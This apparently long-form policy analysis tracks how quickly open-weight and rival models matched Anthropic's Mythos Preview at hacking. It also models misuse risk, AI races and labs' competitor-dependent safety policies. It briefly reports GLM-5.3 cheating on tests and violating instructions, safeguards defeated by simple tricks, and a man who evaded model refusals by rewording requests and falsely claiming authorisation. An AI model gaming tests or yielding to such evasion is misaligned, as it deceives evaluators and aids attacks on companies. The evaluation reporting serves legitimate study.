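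Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make the related argument in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy because they have become far more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships comparable to Britain's within a few years. China had much better access to foreign technology, including through espionage, but struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter because its engineers could not learn from stolen files how to make so many demanding parts work together.

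Huawei knows what Nvidia's chips can do but still produces a small fraction of their total computing power. Training a frontier model also takes tacit skill and a great deal of money, which should slow laboratories trying to catch up. These barriers matter much less to everyone else once a laboratory releases its model's weights, because the file copies perfectly and its users don't need to know how the model was trained. If a laboratory in Beijing succeeds after a slow and expensive effort and releases its weights, thousands of people can have the same capability within a day, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

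Users still need some skill. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes a test in which the security company Semgrep asked models to find one common kind of flaw, with a scoring system that rewarded finding real flaws and penalised false alarms. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent with only a simple prompt, compared with 37 per cent for the best result from Anthropic's Claude Code. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 61 per cent when Semgrep ran it inside its own software for guiding the search. The test was a single run on one dataset, but it suggests that an expert with an ordinary model may do better than a novice with an excellent one.

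### How soon others matched GPT-2 and GPT-3

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it released only a much smaller version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results and hoped only to gain time for discussion. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who four years later saw no appreciable risk from non-Western countries, said he had trained a copy, though he decided not to release it. In August, a little over six months after OpenAI's announcement, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-sized version. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. It required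 no new ideas because OpenAI had already described the method.

GPT-3 spread more slowly. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and sold access to it but never released the weights. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and cost millions of dollars to train. Ben Cottier studied how it spread in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finished training a better model, Gopher, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper but did not announce it until December 2021. Researchers outside the large companies had to wait until May 2022, when Meta offered them the weights of OPT-175B, which it had built to match GPT-3.

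Other developers took about 7 months to match GPT-3 privately, 18 to match it publicly and 23 to release a downloadable equivalent. Someone watching only for downloadable models would have thought OpenAI's lead was more than three times its actual length. Cottier found that the main obstacles to matching GPT-3 were the cost of computing and a shortage of engineers who could train a model across large numbers of chips. Both would have been much smaller problems for DeepMind than for a university.

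### What people expected of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, mostly large technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations were to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

IAPS made the most precise forecast that spring. It took an existing estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and added that lag to Anthropic's release dates. On that basis, adversaries could match Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, by September 2026, and Mythos Preview by November "or sooner".

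Lambert gave a wider range, saying that open developers usually needed 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed laboratories could do, a delay he called a blessing. He expected open models to fall further behind in general ability but was less sure about hacking. Followers should benefit because a model can learn a great deal about programming from public code, but Lambert did not know how much specialist expertise had gone into Mythos Preview. According to SC Media, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

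Others thought the lead was already over or nearly over. Uren (2026) argued in a newsletter on 26 June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, told SC Media that frontier abilities reached open-weight models "in a few weeks".

These forecasts concern different rivals and abilities. Finding a software flaw is a different skill from turning it into a working attack, or *exploit*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits but perhaps a much smaller one in finding flaws. When the maintainers of curl had their heavily checked software examined with Mythos Preview, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise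 several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If the relevant capability is finding flaws, some of it had spread before Anthropic announced the model.

### OpenAI was close behind

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) said defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

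OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview in 23 days. The two companies must have been developing similar abilities at the same time, so the match is little evidence of how quickly Anthropic's methods spread. It does show how short a lead can be when a rival has nearly finished its own model, and the leader has no way of knowing when that is the case.

But the scores of 3 and 2 made OpenAI look closer than it was. Epoch AI explains that testers had evaluated two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3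 of 10.

Ten attempts per model are too few to measure such a difference well. If two equally good models had eight successes in total over 20 attempts, the split would be six to two or more uneven about one time in six. Epoch AI's combined index, which draws on about 15 tests, gives better evidence. On that index, the April version scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). By the summer OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, which beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws.

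### The July tests of open-weight models

In July AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking. One of the paper's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from four months earlier.

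The second test used simulated networks. On one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI combined the two results into a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The range reflects the difference between the two kinds of test and is not a margin of error. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

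AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it had made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, which made them easier to attack than many real networks. AISI also warned that matching February's models did not show whether open developers could repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

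Another July test suggested that this might take some time. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, which had alarmed American investors that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the network in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code an attacker likes, while the best models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

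Semgrep's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, had told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing exploits. K3's results support this, at least for models available by July, and count against Uren's claim that the debate was moot. Yet on The Last Ones, K3 got one step further on average than the 16 steps IAPS reports for Opus 4.6. K3 could therefore be five months behind or much further behind, depending on the test used.

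### GLM-5.3 and the autumn estimates

The gap in writing exploits narrowed within weeks. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai then released the weights.

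Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and reported on 29 September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits by itself and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) more cautiously described the model as near Mythos Preview rather than equal to it. The weights came out a little under five months after Anthropic's April announcement.

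Anthropic was judging a competitor's model, and evidence that an open-weight model is dangerous supports its case for restricting such models. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Epoch AI reported in October that the model had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

GLM-5.3 did less well on Epoch AI's index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. If that gap is measured between release dates, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's finding and Barry's can both be right, because a model may be nearly as good at writing exploits and still lag on an index that includes other tasks.

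Cheating may also have inflated some of GLM-5.3's scores, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model completed multi-stage attacks but also violated its instructions.

### The December test

On 8 December AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June as a successor to Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI judged it modestly better at hacking than Preview. AISI called Kimi the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level and concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

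| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 2 of 10 |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Completed once | Came close |
| Zero Energy, the hardest | Not completed | Not completed |

The scores, which Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, do not show that Kimi is better. Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two of ten. Three in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so AISI could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction. The networks again had no active human defenders, and AISI cautioned that success did not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

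K3.1 Pro was between four and five months behind Mythos 5, whether measured to October, when Moonshot began selling access, or to November, when it released the weights. Each successful attack cost about $42. Lambert's figure of $10,000 a day might be realistic for someone running such a model privately, but people who rent it share that cost with other customers. The expense he pointed to therefore offered less protection than it seemed to in April.

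### Does hacking skill spread more slowly than other skills?

K3's poor results in July were odd for a model only about three months behind the frontier on general tests. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a rival who trains on Claude's answers will get few examples of that skill. AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could not easily have copied.

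CAISI found that the general abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its hacking abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It therefore lagged about two months less in hacking than in general ability. Blocking some answers may slow a rival that relies on distillation, but it will not stop one that develops hacking skills another way.

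A developer can also choose to limit a model's hacking skill. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had reduced the hacking data before releasing the weights. Whatever effect this had, K3.1 Pro still did at least as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, and it refused none of AISI's tasks.

### How the forecasts did

No December result compares K3.1 Pro directly with Mythos Preview. But Mythos 5 is the stronger of the two Anthropic models, so an open-weight model that equals Mythos 5 has probably caught up with Mythos Preview too. That puts the lag at about seven months, from Mythos Preview's announcement to the release of Kimi's weights. If GLM-5.3's exploit results count as matching Mythos Preview, the lag is a little under five months.

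| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS: adversaries match Opus 4.6 by September 2026 | GLM-5.2 matched it on short tasks in June, and K3 did so on The Last Ones in July | Two to three months early |
| IAPS: adversaries match Mythos Preview by November or sooner | GLM-5.3 came near it in August, and K3.1 Pro probably matched it by November | Right |
| Interconnects: open models need 6 to 18 months | About seven months | Right, near the short end |
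| Anthropic: many other companies in 6 to 12 months | OpenAI came close within weeks, and two Chinese companies followed within about seven months | Too slow for the first rival, reasonable for several |
| Uren: the debate is moot by June | K3 was still far behind at writing exploits in July | Too early |
| Mukkamala: a few weeks | Several months | Overestimate of open developers |

Anthropic's and IAPS's forecasts did well for different reasons. Anthropic's range was wide and covered "many" companies, so OpenAI catching up quickly did not contradict it. IAPS named a specific month, but its method was crude because it assumed that Chinese developers would copy a sudden jump as quickly as they had copied ordinary progress.

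A more careful forecast might have been less accurate. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, catching up between March and June 2027. They matched it sooner, so either they improved faster than the old trend or AISI's networks made them look better than Epoch AI's index would have. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, which suggests that progress had sped up at more than one company, and not because of a discovery only Anthropic could use.

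The starting date matters here too. IAPS notes that Anthropic had Mythos Preview ready for its own staff in late February. Counting from then, open-weight models took a little over eight months. That figure is the better one to compare with Lambert's forecast, which counts from when a closed laboratory first has a capability. Glasswing's partners could not use the model until April, so their useful head start was seven months at most.

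Martin reports a newer forecast, which can't yet be checked, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, has completed Zero Energy, a network that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed. If AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model should complete it between January and April.

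## How do misjudged rivals change estimates of harm from AI?

Someone who misjudges how soon others will match a dangerous AI model will also misjudge how much harm those others are likely to do with their own versions. Beliefs about rivals can also create danger more directly, if developers neglect safety because they fear losing a race.

### A calculation of misuse

Suppose a dangerous capability takes *L* months to reach people who can use it without safeguards, and that serious misuse then occurs at a constant monthly rate, λ. The chance of getting through *t* months without any is exp(−λ*t*). The chance of at least one serious misuse by month *T* is therefore

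1 − exp(−λ(*T* − *L*)).

If serious misuse occurs at an invented rate of 0.05 per month once a capability has spread, the chance of it in any single month is just under 5 per cent. The chance within two years is about 26 per cent if the capability takes 18 months to spread, and 57 per cent if it takes 7. An adviser who expects 18 months when it actually takes 7 will report less than half the real risk. Errors of this size are plausible, since open-weight models took about seven months to match Mythos Preview and some forecasts had allowed for 18.

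The lag matters less over a longer period. After five years, the probability is 88 per cent with the long lag and 93 per cent with the short one. An error in λ can matter far more than an error in the lag. If the true rate is 0.005, the two-year probability is only 3 per cent with the long lag and 8 per cent with the short one. Someone who correctly expected a lag of 7 months but used the higher rate would report a two-year probability of 57 per cent instead of 8 per cent.

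The formula leaves out defence. While attackers wait for a capability, defenders with early access can find and repair weaknesses, so a longer lag should also lower λ. If λ halves for every six months of preparation, the chance of serious misuse within two years is about 32 per cent with a lag of 7 months and under 4 per cent with a lag of 18. Provided that defenders use the time, the longer lag cuts the risk by a factor of more than eight, compared with about two without defence.

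The single number λ also covers everything between having a capability and doing harm with it. Someone has to want to cause harm, choose a target, obtain whatever else the attack needs and avoid being stopped. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to estimate this step using historical cases and expert judgement, and notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take lone attackers. A constant rate ignores the size of each incident, and some of the incidents it counts would have happened without AI.

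Misuse also occurs before month *L*. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models with safeguards, to help him hack at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus flagged nine. Each time, he got what he wanted by rewording the request, so *L* was already close to zero for some kinds of attack.

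### What experts expected in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of how a gain in AI capability would change forecasts of harm. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 per cent. The experts' median rose to 1.5 per cent when they were asked to assume that, by early 2026, an AI model had matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

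Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts had underestimated AI developers by more than five years, and this affected their estimate of harm as well as their timetable. Suppose one person held both median views, putting the chance of harm at 0.3 per cent overall and at 1.5 per cent if AI passed the test by early 2026. The overall figure has to include the futures in which AI passes, and a fifth of 1.5 is already 0.3, so that person cannot have given AI more than a one in five chance of passing. Once o3 had passed, they would have to raise their estimate to about 1.5 per cent to be consistent, unless they now thought that passing the test was a weaker sign of danger.

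This risk is much smaller than the one in the invented example. If AI accounts for the whole increase from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent a year, λ is about 0.001 a month. Shortening the lag from 18 months to 7 would raise the added chance of such an epidemic within two years from 0.6 to 1.7 per cent. That is still a large increase for an event that would kill more than 100,000 people.

The experts also thought that safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25 per cent, but it fell to 0.4 per cent with two protections in place. First, companies would keep their best models closed and make their safeguards hard to defeat. Second, the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. A rival that releases an equally capable open-weight model removes much of the first protection,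 but the second still works.

A later experiment found an error in the opposite direction. In 2025 the non-profit organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report 77 forecasters' predictions of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

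| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all groups | 12% | 27% |
| Median of 30 forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was small enough to be due to chance, so the trial found no measurable benefit from AI. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, although with only 17 virologists this may also be chance. After years of practice, they may have forgotten how hard these tasks are for beginners. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

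Experts therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar contrast, with novices who used AI matching or outperforming experts on biology tasks at a computer. This fits the earlier evidence about tacit knowledge. However, the laboratory trial used models from summer 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The forecasters expected only 7 per cent of AI users to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. That figure could easily be too low, given how badly experts had underestimated AI's progress on tests.

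### Lambert reconsiders open models and hacking

Predictions about hacking are easier to check because the capability people feared has already spread. In early autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that its weights had been public for over a month without much visible effect. He accepted that the release would have led to more attacks, but expected it to speed up existing trouble rather than create a new level of danger.

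Critical software flaws were then disclosed in a wave that some called "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software.

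Lambert also reviewed others' predictions. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had warned that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thinks this language was exaggerated and led officials to see the model as a weapon. Anthropic's warning is hard to prove wrong because it gives neither a probability nor a date. Lambert conceded that some people concerned about AI safety had described the coming instability reasonably.

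His best argument is that an exploit does not cause harm by itself. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. A criminal would still have to bring victims to the site and profit from the files before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

But one quiet month is weak evidence that a danger is small. Even at the invented rate of 0.05, any given month has a 95 per cent chance of passing without serious misuse. Defenders had also been working with Mythos Preview for more than four months when GLM-5.3's weights came out. They would not have had that preparation if the weights had leaked in April, so September's calm is a poor guide to what would have happened then. October's disclosures do not measure harm well either, because defenders found many of the flaws in order to fix them.

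### A race between two teams

The second danger, that developers will neglect safety to win, depends on what they believe about each other. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of such a race in 2016. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) describe and extend this model in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Each team has a capability, *x*, and chooses an amount of it, *s*, from 0 to 1, to give up for safety. Its performance in the race is then *x* − *s*. The team with the higher performance wins and builds the technology, which works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone.

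Suppose two teams are enemies, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Each knows only its own capability, and expects its rival to devote half of whatever it has to safety. The rival's performance, which is the capability it doesn't devote to safety, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A team with capability *x* that devotes *s* to safety therefore has a chance of *x* − *s* of winning, and a chance of *s*(*x* − *s*) of winning without a disaster. The latter is highest when *s* is half of *x*, so both teams do best by devoting half of their capability to safety. A team with a capability of 1.6 devotes 0.8 to safety, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent.

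If each team also learns the other's capability, the leader can set its safety level equal to its lead, up to the maximum of 1. If it chooses a higher level, the rival can overtake it by neglecting safety. When a team with a capability of 1.6 learns that its rival has 1.5, it cuts its safety level from 0.8 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 per cent to 90 per cent. If it learns instead that its rival has only 0.4, it can choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

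In this example, the harm from discovering close races outweighs the benefit from discovering uneven ones. Averaged over every possible pair of teams, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when each also knows the other's. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information raised the risk under a wide range of assumptions, as long as the teams were hostile enough.

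The same example can show what happens when the leader, with its capability of 1.6, is sure about its rival but wrong.

| Rival's true capability | What the leader believes | Leader's safety spending | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1.5, an overestimate | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 0.4, an underestimate | 1 | 100%, because the rival wins |

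In the last row, the rival expects to lose and spends nothing on safety, but wins because the leader has been too relaxed. If the rival knew about the leader's mistake, it could spend almost 0.9 on safety and still win, and the chance of disaster would be only a little over 10 per cent. Overrating a weak rival does more damage in this example, but underrating a strong one can also turn out very badly.

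### When luck matters and losers are dangerous too

In this model, the slightest lead guarantees victory, and only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues consider both features extreme. They instead let luck affect the result, and use a number called *decisiveness* to describe how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning.

Suppose two equally capable teams are each spending 0.8 on safety, and one considers cutting its spending to 0.7, which would give it a performance lead of 0.1. In a standard formula of the kind Emery and colleagues use, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × 0.1)), where *m* is decisiveness. If *m* is 100, the cut raises its chance of winning from 50 per cent to nearly 100, and its chance of winning without a disaster from 40 per cent to 70, so the team benefits from the cut. If *m* is 2, its chance of winning rises only to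 55 per cent and its chance of winning without a disaster falls from 40 per cent to 38, so it does better to keep spending 0.8.

Luck therefore changes the effect of information. Emery and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness is high, and often makes it safer at more moderate levels. Teams that learn they are far apart spend much more on safety, and only closely matched teams still have a strong reason to cut safety spending. Teams that don't know how their capabilities compare keep taking risks.

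The risk of disaster is higher if a losing team's technology is also dangerous. If the winner's safety level is 0.8 and the loser's is 0.2, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent when only the winner's level counts, but 50 per cent when both count equally. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take more risks. Each team also has less reason to invest in safety when its rival's carelessness can undo the benefit.

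It is unclear how decisive a small lead would be in the real AI race. The gap between open-weight and closed models nearly closed and then reopened within about six weeks in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that a small lead in released models is not very decisive. But a laboratory that used AI to speed up its own research might turn a small lead into a permanent one. This uncertainty affects whether companies should share more about their progress. According to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has decided to publish how well its models predict text over time, to help create a common measure of progress. In the race model, such figures would help if they showed that companies were far apart, but could make the race more dangerous if they showed a close contest in which a small lead was decisive.

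### When nobody can see whether a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model of two firms to work out why.

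Each firm improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. The more advanced technology carries a continuing risk of a disaster that would destroy both firms' profits, and the risk ends only when both have stopped. A firm that has stopped still earns money from what it has built, but loses ground if its rival carries on. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

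If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, they eventually stop racing. Beyond some level of technology, further improvement is not worth the risk, even to a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

A firm has less reason to stop first if its rival will be slow to learn that it has stopped. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1 per cent a month and the rival will stop as soon as it learns that the first firm has. If the news takes three months on average, with a constant chance of arriving each month, the rival's work has about a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster before it stops. If the news takes three years on average, the chance is about 26 per cent. The first firm also loses ground to its rival until the news arrives. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels slowly enough,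 both firms may race until disaster is certain, although both would rather stop. When news travels fast enough, they always stop eventually, but they go further than they would if they could observe each other perfectly.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other, they always race to disaster, even when both are willing to stop. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two firms that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Overestimating a rival's determination can therefore be enough to cause the disaster that both firms fear. This is an error about intent, and Belfield gives a historical parallel in which the United States raced to build an atomic bomb that Germany had already decided against building.

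Detecting a rival's stop faster does not always help. A firm that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops may prefer to wait, and if the rival thinks the same way, neither stops first. But fast detection also means that a firm that stops first will not be alone for long. At moderate levels of trust, improving detection from slow to fairly fast can therefore make an early stop impossible to sustain, and improving it further can make one possible again.

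The assumption that firms stop permanently does not fit a temporary pause well, and a firm gives up less by trying one. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. A company can pause in this way without being sure that others will follow.

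### What company safety policies say about competitors

Two leading companies have written judgements about rivals into their safety rules. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

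Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework in September to assess its new model, Astra. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs, which suggests roughly how much a company might save by relaxing its rules.

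Because the clause applies only after a rival releases a system, OpenAI can usually test that system before deciding whether to relax its own rules. Test results are a better basis for that decision than rumours about what a rival might be building. GLM-5.3, with its weak safeguards, looks like the kind of release the clause describes. OpenAI would have to judge how capable such a model was and whether relaxing its own rules would add to the harm.

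Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has more detailed provisions. It took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever others did. Anthropic dropped this approach because, it argued, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes an initially rather negative reaction to the change, which removed Anthropic's commitment to pause, but notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

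The new policy has three commitments that depend on competitors.

| What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed while it has a significant lead |
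| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

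"Highly capable" refers to AI that can automate research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. AI also meets this threshold if its progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, provided the speedup plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to accelerate further.

The first commitment may soon have practical consequences. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. If Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model imminently, whether it has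 promised to delay depends largely on how close it thinks its competitors are.

If Anthropic overestimated any competitor, it would be released from this promise, because it would no longer believe it had a significant lead. Not knowing how capable its competitors are would also release it, since the promise applies only when there is clear evidence that nobody else is close. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. If it underestimated its competitors, it might delay and let a less careful company overtake it, which is the outcome it changed the policy to avoid.

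The Chinese lag matters less here because the promise covers all competitors, including OpenAI, which came close to Mythos Preview within weeks. Anthropic has not promised to delay if OpenAI is also close to automating research, even if every Chinese company is years behind. The policy still lets Anthropic slow down in other circumstances, and the company says it would strongly consider doing so.

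### Cutting safety because of an overrated rival

Governments can respond to a feared rival as companies do. In 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the Trump administration has promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, an American rush to build it could provoke China into racing. They also point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so the two sides could easily disagree about who is ahead.

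Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts that Chinese developers are close but argues against removing safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri notes that the gap between American and Chinese systems on one measure fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. If a lead disappears that quickly, giving up lasting protections to extend it is not worthwhile. The argument is strongest for ordinary commercial and military advantages, and weaker if the first country to automate AI research could pull permanently ahead, because even a lead of a few months might then be decisive.

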